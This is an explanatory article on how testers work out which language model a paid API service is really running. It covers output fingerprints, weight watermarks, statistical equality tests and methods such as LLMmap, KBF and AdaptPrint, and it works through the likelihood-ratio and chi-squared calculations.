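# Identifying a Deployed AI Model from Its Answers: Output Fingerprints, Weight Watermarks and Query Tests

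## What does it mean to identify a deployed model by questioning it?

Identifying a deployed AI model means working out which model produces a service's answers. The person investigating often has only query access, also called black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. Most customers use large language models this way. A company runs the model on its own machines, and customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) says that "a deployed language model is usually a name behind an API." The customer asks for a model by name and gets text back.

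Nothing in that exchange ties the name to a particular model. A model consists of an architecture and its weights, the numbers learned in training. Only the operator, who runs the model and controls what the service returns, can see which weights are loaded. Operators have ordinary reasons to load a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sells access to Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, but answers with the 70-billion version because it costs less to run. A provider may also reroute requests when one model is under heavy load. Audits of real services have found outright substitutes as well as mismatches with innocent explanations.

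### From weights to a visible answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The serving software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) set out in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*:

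p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The model's weights determine these probabilities. To a tester without access to the weights, the model is a probability distribution over answers to each question, which the tester learns about one answer at a time.

The software running a model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, known as sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name a color gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 and "green" 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes roughly 0.94 to 0.06, and at temperature 2 roughly 0.67 to 0.33. At temperature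 0 the software always takes the most likely token. If the operator halves the temperature from 1, a tester who expects "green" in a fifth of the answers would see it in about one in seventeen, and might wrongly suspect a different model.

The operator can also put a system prompt, a sometimes long set of instructions that the customer usually does not see, before the customer's message. When Parikh sent a one-line question to xAI's Grok 4.7 through the reseller OpenRouter, it was billed as 1,247 input tokens, while the same question to GPT-4o was billed as 12.

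A model's answers vary even at temperature 0 with the same weights and the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, cited by Parikh, Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several kinds of chip and batch size. They barely changed when a token was almost certain or almost impossible, but changed significantly when its probability was between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a problem for testers because a model's contested answers also fall in that range.

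For this reason, a tester has to compare distributions of outputs rather than use the simplest check, which is to look for an exact match with text from a local copy of the claimed model. Cai and colleagues tried exact matching with two small open models on 100 questions at temperature 0, and the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched their own.

Some changes alter the weights themselves. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which reduces the computing resources needed to run the model. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers behavior without copying the weights.

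*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates such model-layer changes from system-layer changes, which include new system prompts, safety classifiers, document retrieval and the routing of requests between models. An outsider sees only the combined effect of both layers.

### How much the tester can see

Some services return not only text but also log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens. These are far more informative than the tokens alone. The answer "blue" is compatible with almost any probability for "blue", but a log-probability of −0.51 means the probability was 0.6. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, Cohere and Together AI returned them for only one token, and Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Operators can stop returning log-probabilities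 at any time.

White-box access means being able to read a model's weights or internal computations. A tester can have different access to the deployed model and the model it is compared with. For example, *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditing method from TokenRhythm Technologies, reads only text from the service, but it needs the full weights of the claimed model on the tester's own machine to calculate how unlikely that model would be to produce the text.

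### Recognition, lineage and exact identity

Researchers use a service's answers to study three different questions, which they often discuss together. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), for example, reviews work on all three under the single heading of black-box model identification. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), however, treats recovering a model's family and verifying its claimed identity as separate research questions.

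Recognition means identifying which known model is answering. The tester keeps a list of candidate models, each with a profile of how it typically answers, and picks the one whose profile best matches the answers received. If the model isn't on the list, the tester will usually mistake it for its closest relative there.

Lineage refers to whether one model is derived from another. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count a model as derived if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters, whether as a direct copy or after fine-tuning or quantization. Under that definition, a model distilled into fresh weights is not a descendant, however similar its answers are.

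Exact identity is the strictest of the three. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames it as a statistical test of whether the service's answers follow the same probability distribution as the reference's answers. The reference is a trusted copy of the claimed model, or trusted answers from it. This kind of test is called an equality test.

The correct answers can diverge. Suppose an operator claims to serve Llama 3 8B but might really be running any of three things.

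| What the service runs | Which known model is it? | Does it descend from Llama 3 8B? | Is it exactly Llama 3 8B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | Yes | Yes |
| A lightly fine-tuned copy | Llama 3 8B is the nearest | Yes | No |
| Mistral 7B, an unrelated model | Mistral 7B | No | No |

Customers and developers need different results for the copy in the middle row. Gao and colleagues made such a copy by training Llama 3 8B for only 42 more steps, and their equality test distinguished it from the original more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages to continue. A customer who paid for the original needs a test that detects this change, while a developer looking for stolen copies needs a method that still matches the copy to the original.

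Evidence that two models answer alike can also be mistaken for evidence that one was built from the other. Parikh found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match on one-word questions among a panel of 94 models. This is a strong recognition result, but as Parikh says, it does not prove that either model derives from the other.

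Researchers also disagree about what "exactly" should cover. Cai and colleagues count an 8-bit quantized version of the claimed model as a substitute. *API-TAIL* accepts advertised 8-bit weights as honest, along with a range of temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, on the grounds that honest providers serve one model in many ways. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, require the whole configuration to match, including prompts, filters and hardware. This suits safety work, where a new system prompt may invalidate an earlier finding even if the weights are unchanged. A tester has to choose a definition before collecting data, because the same answers can pass under one and fail under another.

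Xu and colleagues use "model fingerprinting" both for traits a model has anyway and for marks someone added, whereas Shao and colleagues use it only for the traits. In the narrower usage, an output fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that nobody put there, and a weight watermark is a mark that a developer trains or edits into the weights to check for later. A text watermark, by contrast, is a statistical signal that the sampling software adds while the model writes. An operator can apply the same text watermark to several models, so finding one does little to identify which weights produced the text.

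### False positives and power

An equality test's false-positive rate is how often it flags an operator who is serving the claimed model, and its power is how often it detects a substitute when one is being served. Gao and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 5% and reached a median power of 77% against a range of alterations, using about ten answers per prompt.

Suppose a tester applies a test with those two figures to 1,000 services, of which 100 run a substitute. The test will catch about 77 of the substitutes, but it will also flag about 45 of the 900 honest operators, so more than a third of its accusations will be wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 services run a substitute, the same test will flag about 8 of them and about 50 honest operators, so about six in seven accusations will be wrong. The share of wrong accusations therefore depends on how common substitution is, which the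 tester usually does not know.

Many errors have a lasting cause, so testing every flagged service a second time would often repeat them. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, put extra system prompts in front of unchanged models, two text-based tests wrongly rejected them 67% and 53% of the time. Repeating a test under the same prompt would mostly give the same wrong result. A second test would help if the errors were pure chance, since an honest operator would then fail twice only once in 400 times.

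A test's power depends on which model was substituted and how much of the traffic it answered, so a power figure means little unless both are stated. Gao and colleagues compared answers character by character and detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some close relatives in the Llama family. In one setting, *API-TAIL* used 200 requests to test whether an older Qwen release had been substituted for a newer one. The test's power was 73% when the older model answered a quarter of the requests, 33% when it answered a tenth and 9% when it answered a twentieth.

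In a lineage test, by contrast, similarity is the incriminating result, so a false positive wrongly labels an independent developer a copyist. Small trials give little assurance that a test avoids this error. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tried to tell whether two models belong to the same family from the number of input tokens that services report for identical texts. The method sorted all 12 development pairs correctly. Only six of 12 fresh pairs yielded enough data. Among those six, the method missed two of the four same-family pairs and correctly separated both unrelated pairs. With just two unrelated pairs, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate on such pairs runs from 34% to 100%.

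### Who needs an answer, and what they can compare against

A developer that has lost control of its weights wants to establish a suspect model's lineage. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight model to the sharing site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a partner firm. Xu and colleagues also cite a breach of an open license. In the same year, the team behind Llama3-V released a model built on MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without attribution, and withdrew it after public scrutiny. A developer in this position has the best reference for comparison, since it holds the original weights and possibly the training data, and it can add a watermark before release. But it may only be able to query the suspect model.

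A reseller's customer usually wants to know whether the service is running exactly the model it claims. If that model has open weights, the customer can download them and run a reference copy, though most users lack the hardware for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. If the model is closed, Wang and colleagues suggest using the vendor's official API as the reference. Someone who buys directly from the vendor has no independent reference, and can at best compare the service's current answers with those it gave last month.

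An evaluator who tested a model before release wants to know whether the public is getting the same one. The evaluator typically has a record of past answers, perhaps with continued access to the test version, but seldom has the weights. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that all of them provide versioned identifiers, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model being served is the one in the published evaluation. OpenAI has offered a field called system_fingerprint, which labels the configuration that handled a request. Despite its name, the label is the operator's own statement rather than a trait of the model. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels over two months with a fixed prompt and settings. Requests to each of the six model names they queried returned at least 37 different values, and no value covered more than 19% of the responses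 for a name.

The last case is a party to an agreement, such as a state that has accepted limits on AI development in return for others doing the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists criteria for evaluation in this setting, the first of which is that inspectors are confident they are examining the model of interest, such as the one in deployment or the one from a declared training run. The party may have no copy of the model, because developers guard their weights. It might instead hold a weight commitment, a short published value that binds the operator to one exact set of weights without revealing them. But nobody can compute that value from a model's answers, so checking it requires some access to the machines or evidence from the operator.

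## How do ordinary answers reveal which model wrote them?

Most questions leave choices open, such as which example to give or how to begin the first sentence, so two language models can both answer well but differently. A model's usual choices depend on how its developer trained it. *One Token Is Enough*, a July 2026 study by Tomáš Bruckner, lists several causes of the differences in models' one-word answers. The word frequencies in a model's training text affect how likely it is to produce each word. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer, which shifts those probabilities. Models also have different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so a word that is one token for one model may be several for another.

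Some differences between models exist before training. Models start with random weights, and Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SeedPrints* that an untrained model already has reproducible preferences for certain tokens, which they could still measure throughout training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also reports that biases from the random starting weights persist in the trained model. Two models could therefore differ slightly even if they were trained on the same text.

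An operator's settings also shape the answers. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) note that a model can produce safe replies under one configuration and toxic ones under another, and they built a method to identify the exact configuration. The method prompts the model for a random sequence of two symbols and measures how the sequence departs from randomness. *One Sequence Is Enough* reports that this method's accuracy from a single query was below 70% among 237 configured models. Most other methods instead look for habits that stay the same when the system prompt and temperature change.

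### Asking the model its name

The obvious method is to ask the service which model it is. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tried this in *LLMmap* and found that only a few models, mostly open ones, correctly gave their name or origin. Their answers usually identified only the family, such as Llama or Phi. Only one tested model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version.

Many of the other models gave a wrong name. A model learns its name from its training text, and developers often include text that other companies' models wrote. SOLAR-10.7B and OpenChat 3.5 both named OpenAI as their developer, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Further training can change the answer. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named Meta, but a version fine-tuned on medical data named OpenAI. An operator can also write a false name into the system prompt.

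A model's wrong answers about its identity can still help a tester, because each model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi, so asking a model what it is can distinguish two models from one family. Pasquini and colleagues found that "Who created you?" worked best, because the system prompt affected replies to it less than replies to "What's your name?" A tester can compare the reply with those of known models, but shouldn't assume it is true.

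### Recognizing a writing style

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort items into categories. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict which model had written a text. They did this by fine-tuning text embedding models on the answers of several language models. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and wording. Bruckner gives the classifiers' accuracy as 97% when choosing among five models, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy stayed high across different sets of prompts and combinations of models.

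This approach needs no special questions, so a tester can apply it to answers collected for another purpose. However, it can misjudge text that falls outside its categories or near the border between them. *Beyond Via* (2026) applied the code from Sun and colleagues to academic abstracts, with six categories for language models and one for human authors. The classifier fairly often attributed human-written abstracts to a language model.

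Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FDLLM*, extended the approach to 20 models. They gathered 90,000 texts, half in English and half in Chinese, and fine-tuned a language model to name the source of a single text. Accuracy on newly released models such as GPT-4.1 averaged 95%, but only after the researchers added a few labeled samples from those models. On an unfamiliar set of questions that the models answered very similarly, the classifier's macro F1 score was 49.9%. This score combines the share of a model's texts that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model, and gives every model equal weight. The classifier still did better than any competing method, but the result suggests that style is a weak clue when a question leaves little choice in how to answer it.

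### Eight questions and a list of candidates

These classifiers perform closed-set recognition, which assumes that the right model is among the candidates. In open-set recognition, the right model may be missing, so the method should be able to return "none of these". A tester querying a commercial service usually faces the open-set problem, because new models appear constantly and some are never publicly released.

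For LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues wanted questions that different models answer differently but that a single model answers consistently under different system prompts. They wrote about 50 candidates and used a search procedure to choose eight that work well together. The candidates include questions about the model itself, harmful requests, ethical questions such as "Is racism wrong?" and sentences that mix several languages. Harmful requests are useful because models word their refusals differently, and because a model tends to refuse them regardless of the role its system prompt assigns.

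The tester sends the eight questions, and an embedding model turns each question and reply into numbers. A small neural network then combines these numbers to identify which model wrote the replies. To train the network, the researchers ran each of 42 models in 75 configurations, which varied the temperature and system prompt and sometimes added retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. They tested the network on configurations that shared no system prompt or template with the training set.

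The closed-set version identified the right model 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. It did worst on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with closely related models such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

For open-set use, the network produces a signature, a list of 384 numbers, and the tester looks for the nearest signature in a database. Anyone can then add a new model without retraining the network. Accuracy was 91% for models seen in training and 81.2% for models added later. A separate classifier judges whether the nearest signature is close enough to count as a match. It correctly judged whether a model was in the database 82.3% of the time, on a task where half the cases were new models, so guessing would score 50%.

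Later tests by other groups produced much lower figures. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested LLMmap on 12 models under 18 system prompts, many of them long, like those commercial services use. LLMmap picked the right model from 27 candidates 36.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 57.4% when the candidates were only the 12 models and the reference answers were collected under the other system prompts. The paper promotes a competing method, but its result fits the way LLMmap works, since LLMmap asks short questions and a long system prompt can influence a reply more than a short question does. Ordinary safety filters can also block LLMmap's questions. One filter for off-topic requests rejected 133 of the 144 combinations of question and service.

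### One-word answers

Bruckner used questions that look like ordinary traffic and measured how often each answer came back. The ten tasks were to name a random number from 1 to 100, a random number from 1 to 10, a random letter, word, color, animal and city, a favorite number, a favorite color, and the result of a coin flip. He asked each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 combinations. He used a fixed system prompt that required a one-word answer, and he turned off any reasoning mode so that the model would answer at once.

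He put the questions to 165 models through OpenRouter. Most models answered each question 30 times at temperature 1, and the expensive ones 15 times. Collecting the roughly 326,000 responses cost $34.44, or 21 cents per model.

In the median case, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 samples. Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

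To compare two models, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers to each question. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

where the sums run over all possible answers x. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The distance between two models is the average over all the questions. Even two batches of answers from one model differ by chance, and the median distance between such batches was 0.140. The median between different models was 0.463.

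To check a claimed model, a tester sets a threshold between those values and rejects the claim if the distance exceeds it. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects honest operators as often as it accepts impostors. It was 7.3% with all 40 questions (asked 15 times each), 10.6% with eight questions (about 120 queries), and 23.3% with a single question. Most of the 27,060 impostor trials paired models from different families, but a dishonest operator would be more likely to substitute a smaller model from the same family, which is probably harder to detect.

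The test also weakens when the trusted answers come from a different provider than the one under test. Bruckner found an AUC of 0.971 when both sets of answers came from the same mix of providers and 0.880 when they came from different ones. AUC here is the probability that a true match scores as closer than a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of those providers may have been serving altered models, so part of the drop could reflect real differences between the models.

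The same distances can suggest a model's family. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. This method assigns every model to a family, even a model that belongs to none of the candidates. It also failed for an Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3, whose answers were closer to Qwen's than to other Llama models' after heavy further training.

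*One Sequence Is Enough*, from November 2026, tries to get the same kind of information from a single request. The prompt asks for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, chosen on instinct. The researchers collected 5,036 such answers from 51 models and trained a classifier on how often each number appeared and the order of the numbers. The classifier named the right model 92.7% of the time from one answer and 97.1% from four. It is a closed-set method, so it always picks one of the 51 models.

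### A worked example with favorite numbers

Suppose a tester knows that a service runs either DeepSeek V3.1 or DeepSeek V3.2, and repeatedly asks it for a random number from 1 to 100. Two web pages based on Bruckner's open data list each model's most common answer. *DeepSeek V3.1 Behavioral Fingerprint* reports that V3.1 answered 42 in 21 of 30 trials. *DeepSeek V3.2 Behavioral Fingerprint* reports that V3.2's most common answer was 37, in 7 of 30 trials, so V3.2 answered 42 at most seven times. The calculation below assumes exactly seven, which makes the two models as hard to tell apart as the data allow.

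The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. An answer of 42 has a ratio of (21/30) ÷ (7/30) = 3 in favor of V3.1. Any other number has a ratio of (9/30) ÷ (23/30), or about 0.39, which favors V3.2. If the answers are independent, the ratios multiply, so after n answers of which k are 42,

likelihood ratio = 3ᵏ × (9/23)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

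The tester multiplies this by their starting odds to get the new odds. The table shows a typical run from a service that uses V3.1, first for a tester who thought the two models equally likely and then for one who gave V3.1 a 1% chance.

| Answers so far | Answers of 42 | Likelihood ratio | Odds on V3.1, starting from even | Odds on V3.1, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 33 |
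| 5 | 4 | about 32 | 32 to 1 | about 1 to 3 |
| 20 | 14 | about 17,000 | 17,000 to 1 | about 170 to 1 |

Short runs of answers are unreliable. If 42 had appeared three times in the first five answers instead of four times, the ratio would have been about 4 instead of 32.

The last row is also less certain than it looks, because the reference figures come from only 30 answers per model. A model that produced 42 in 7 of 30 trials might actually produce it 41% of the time. In that case, the same 20 answers would give a ratio of only about 31. To be more confident, the tester would need more answers from both the reference models and the service.

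The calculation also assumes that one of the two models is running. Suppose the service actually runs Qwen3-Max and answers 42 all 20 times. The ratio would favor V3.1 over V3.2 by about 3.5 billion to 1, although neither is running. The tester could notice the problem by checking how likely V3.1 is to produce those answers. A model that says 42 in 70% of its answers would say it 20 times in a row only about once in 1,250 attempts. An open-set method needs a check like this because comparing candidates can't show that all of them fit poorly.

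### Questions made for one model

A tester who holds a model's weights can look for a prompt that only this model answers in a certain way. TRAP and ProFLingo developed this approach in 2024. The tester chooses a reply in advance and uses the weights to calculate which changes to the prompt would make that reply more likely. After many rounds of changes, the model reliably gives the chosen reply, while unrelated models are not expected to. TRAP uses such prompts to check a model's identity, and ProFLingo uses them to test whether one model derives from another.

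These methods don't need a list of candidates, because a model that fails to give the expected reply doesn't match. But they require the reference model's weights, and Bruckner points out that an operator can recognize such distinctive prompts. They may also be less accurate than they sound. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested TRAP with up to 200 queries per model on 149 models, many of them modified versions of others. Its AUC for telling related pairs from unrelated ones was 0.712. A newer method, LLMPrint, searches for prompts that make a model consistently prefer certain tokens. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five base models and around 700 variants of them, and reports high detection rates with almost no false positives.

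*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, also prepares questions for one model, but it needs only query access and its questions look ordinary. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, so those questions don't distinguish them. On very obscure facts, a model's answers are guesses that change each time. Between the two are facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it often repeats a particular answer that other models don't give. This answer can be wrong, since a mistake that a model makes every time identifies it just as well.

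Fang and colleagues measured how often four models repeated their own answers and how often they matched one another's. On questions at the edge of its knowledge, a model repeated its earlier answer 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave that answer 44% to 79% of the time. On common facts, the other models gave the same answer 78% to 96% of the time. On very obscure facts, a model repeated its own earlier answer only 39% to 45% of the time.

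The method has three steps:

1. The tester asks the reference model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, then asks about each one under several settings and keeps the questions that always get the same answer.
2. The tester asks the reference model the remaining questions again, to see how often it contradicts its stored answers, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate.
3. The tester puts the questions to the service and counts the mismatches. If the count would be very unlikely at the upper limit, with a probability below 5%, the tester concludes that the service is different.

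For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 224 questions remained after the first step, and the model's own answers disagreed on 1.3% of them. The upper limit is then about 4.4%, so a service would fail the test if it had 16 or more mismatches.

In tests on 16 commercial models, using 105 to 681 questions per model, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model, and none in 28 checks in a later round with newer models and fresh questions. With only 28 checks in that round, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%. Across six configurations that varied the system prompt and temperature, KBF still caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 checks, while LLMmap, which Fang and colleagues adapted for the same task, caught 46 and raised 19 false alarms.

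One check of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions. Like an equality test, KBF can only show whether a service matches the reference, and it can't identify which other model is running if the two differ.

### Small changes to the question

Shao and colleagues proposed that the way a model's answers change when the question changes slightly might identify it better than the answers themselves. Their argument starts from a single unit of a neural network,

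Y = f(WX + K)

where X is the input, Y the output, W a weight, K a constant and f a curved function. The output reflects W only after f has compressed it. The slope of the output with respect to the input is

dY/dX = W f′(WX + K)

and here W also appears outside the function, as a direct multiplier. The researchers prove that, under a simplifying approximation, the slope contains more than four times as much Fisher information about W as the output does. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown quantity.

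Their method, ZeroPrint, estimates something similar for text. It takes two code-completion prompts and makes four variants of each by replacing words with near-synonyms. It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, for 200 queries, and converts each prompt and answer into a list of 768 numbers. It then estimates a matrix that describes how changes in the prompt affect the answer, and compares the matrices of two models.

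ZeroPrint's AUC on the 149 models was 0.720, compared with TRAP's 0.712, a difference within the margin of error. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it detected 36.6% of the related pairs. One likely reason it didn't do better is that the matrix has almost 590,000 entries, while each estimate uses only four variants of a prompt. With 14 variants, the AUC rose to 0.778. The proof concerns one unit with numerical inputs, so it gives limited support to a method that works with whole sentences and an entire model.

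### Choosing questions from earlier replies

The methods described so far all use questions chosen before the tester contacts the service. These questions can fail when the service won't answer them, as when a shopping assistant declines to complete computer code. Li and colleagues designed AdaptPrint to fit its questions to the service. A helper model writes a question on the service's own topic that calls for a structured explanation, because an open request like "write a romantic poem" would get a different answer every time, and a simple factual question would get the same answer from every model.

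AdaptPrint then compares the service with each candidate in three ways. It asks the candidates the same question and compares their replies with the service's. It gives them the first part of the service's reply, asks them to continue, and compares the result with what the service wrote. Finally, it sends the service and the candidates the earlier exchange with a follow-up question written by the helper model, and compares their replies. The last two comparisons are based on the idea that a long passage of the service's text influences a candidate more than the unknown system prompt would. In a preliminary test of four models by Li and colleagues, each model generally assigned the highest probability to text it had written.

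Each starting question requires two queries to the service and five to every candidate. With three starting questions, AdaptPrint identified the right model out of 27 in 80.6% of cases and ranked it among its top five in 92.1%. With one starting question, it was right between 56% and 66% of the time. ZeroPrint scored 48.1% in the same test. AdaptPrint did poorly on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose long replies shared too small a proportion of their phrases with the reference text.

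AdaptPrint can return "none of these" if the best candidate's score is too close to the runner-up's. Raising the required gap rejects more unknown models but also more correct matches. The rule can fail when one wrong candidate is a much closer match than all the others, as in the Qwen3-Max example.

### How far the reported accuracies can be trusted

The table lists the main results. The figures are not directly comparable, because some methods choose a model from a list while others accept or reject a single claim about which model it is, and each group tested different models.

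| Method | Models tested | Input from the service | Reported result | Can it answer "none of these"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 5 at a time | One full answer | 97% correct | No |
| FDLLM | 20 | One text | 95% correct on newly added models; F1 of 49.9% on unfamiliar questions | No |
| LLMmap | 42 | 8 queries | 95.3% correct from a fixed list; 81.2% for models added later | Yes, with 82.3% accuracy |
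| *One Token Is Enough* | 165 | 120 to 600 queries | Equal error rate of 10.6% to 7.3% | It can reject a claimed model |
| *One Sequence Is Enough* | 51 | 1 query | 92.7% correct | No |
| TRAP, as tested by Shao and colleagues | 149 | Up to 200 queries | AUC of 0.712 | It can reject a claimed model |
| KBF | 16 | 105 to 681 questions | 155 of 155 substitutions; 0 of 16 false alarms | It can reject a claimed model |
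| ZeroPrint | 149 | 200 queries | AUC of 0.720 | It can reject a claimed origin |
| AdaptPrint | 27 | 6 queries | 80.6% correct | Yes, with an adjustable threshold |

Chen's token-count study from August 2026 shows how much a result can change on new data. A hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens to every request, so the input-token counts from two services with the same tokenizer should differ by a constant. Chen scores each pair of services by the share of texts that show the most common difference. In development, models from the same family scored at least 0.79 and unrelated models at most 0.53, so Chen set the threshold at 0.725.

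That threshold separated the development pairs perfectly, but the method did worse on 12 new pairs. It couldn't score six of them because of rate limits, account restrictions and missing token counts, and it missed half of the same-family pairs among the other six. Overall, it gave a correct answer for four of the 12.

A larger development set of the same kind might not have prevented this. The method detects a shared tokenizer and request format, but models in one family don't always have these in common. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.79 in development, but two later, dated releases of the same models scored 0.43.

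Other accuracies may fall for the same reason if the test data closely resemble the training data. *One Sequence Is Enough* randomly split answers to the same three prompts into training and test sets, so its 92.7% accuracy applies to new answers to those prompts. It could be lower with an unfamiliar system prompt or a later version of a model. LLMmap's test was stricter because it used new configurations, but its accuracy still dropped sharply when Li and colleagues chose the system prompts. Li and colleagues also recommend thresholds for when AdaptPrint should answer "none of these", but they base them on the same results they use to show how well the thresholds work. Chen avoided that problem by fixing the threshold before looking at the new pairs.

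Bruckner began with 342 entries in OpenRouter's catalog and kept 165. Many of the others were duplicates or specialized models, but he also had to leave out every model that always reasons before it answers, because the reasoning may change which word comes out. He also excluded some flagship chat services that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a single visible word. The 7.3% error rate therefore doesn't measure how well the test would work on such models.

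## How can a tester check that a service runs exactly the model it claims?

Someone who has paid for a particular model may want to check that the service runs exactly that model. An equality test tests whether it does by comparing the service's answers with answers from a reference copy of the model. A recognition method has a broader aim, which is to find the known model that best fits the service's answers.

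Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the service does. Cai and colleagues set out two hypotheses:

H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x

H₁: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x) for at least one prompt x

The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the operator is honest. The tester collects answers from the service and the reference and calculates a p-value, the probability that two samples from a single distribution would differ at least as much as these do. If the p-value is below a level the tester chose beforehand, often 5%, the tester rejects H₀. At the 5% level, an honest operator fails about 5% of the time, provided the reference behaves as an honest service would.

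The tester doesn't need a list of possible substitutes, because H₁ covers every other model, including ones the tester has never heard of. But a rejection doesn't identify the substitute or even show that there is one, since a change of settings can also alter the answers. A pass doesn't prove that the service runs the claimed model either, because the sample may have been too small or the two sources may differ only on prompts that the tester didn't send.

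The test's accuracy depends on the reference answers to which the tester compares the service's answers. If the reference answers come from a trusted copy of the model running with the wrong settings, the test will reject honest operators. If they are the service's own answers from last month, the test can detect a change since then but not a substitute that was already in place.

Long answers are hard to compare directly. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible answers of 50 tokens, and even two sets of answers sampled from the same model may have none in common. Each test therefore reduces the answers to something simpler.

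### A test worked by hand

The easiest approach is to ask questions with only a few possible answers and count how often each comes back. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five such questions. For example, a tester could ask the reference model and the service to pick blue, green or red, 50 times each, and compare the counts.

| | Blue | Green | Red |
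|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Service | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Expected from each if they are the same | 25 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

The bottom row is the average of the two rows above it. Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from it:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Each blue count contributes 5²/25 = 1, each green count 2.5²/17.5 ≈ 0.36, and each red count 2.5²/7.5 ≈ 0.83. The six contributions add up to 4.38. With three possible answers, identical sources would produce a value above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the tester doesn't reject H₀ (p ≈ 0.11).

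If the tester collects 100 answers from each source and the shares stay the same, the statistic doubles to 8.76 and the p-value falls to 0.013. The tester now rejects H₀, because the same difference in shares is less likely to arise by chance in a larger sample.

Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test to combine the results of their five questions. It converts each p-value to a number that becomes very large as the p-value approaches zero, averages the numbers, and converts the average back to a p-value. A very strong result on one question can therefore decide the outcome even if the others provide no evidence, but a moderately strong one can't. If one question gave a p-value of 0.013 and the other four gave 0.5, the combined p-value would be about 0.06 and the service would pass.

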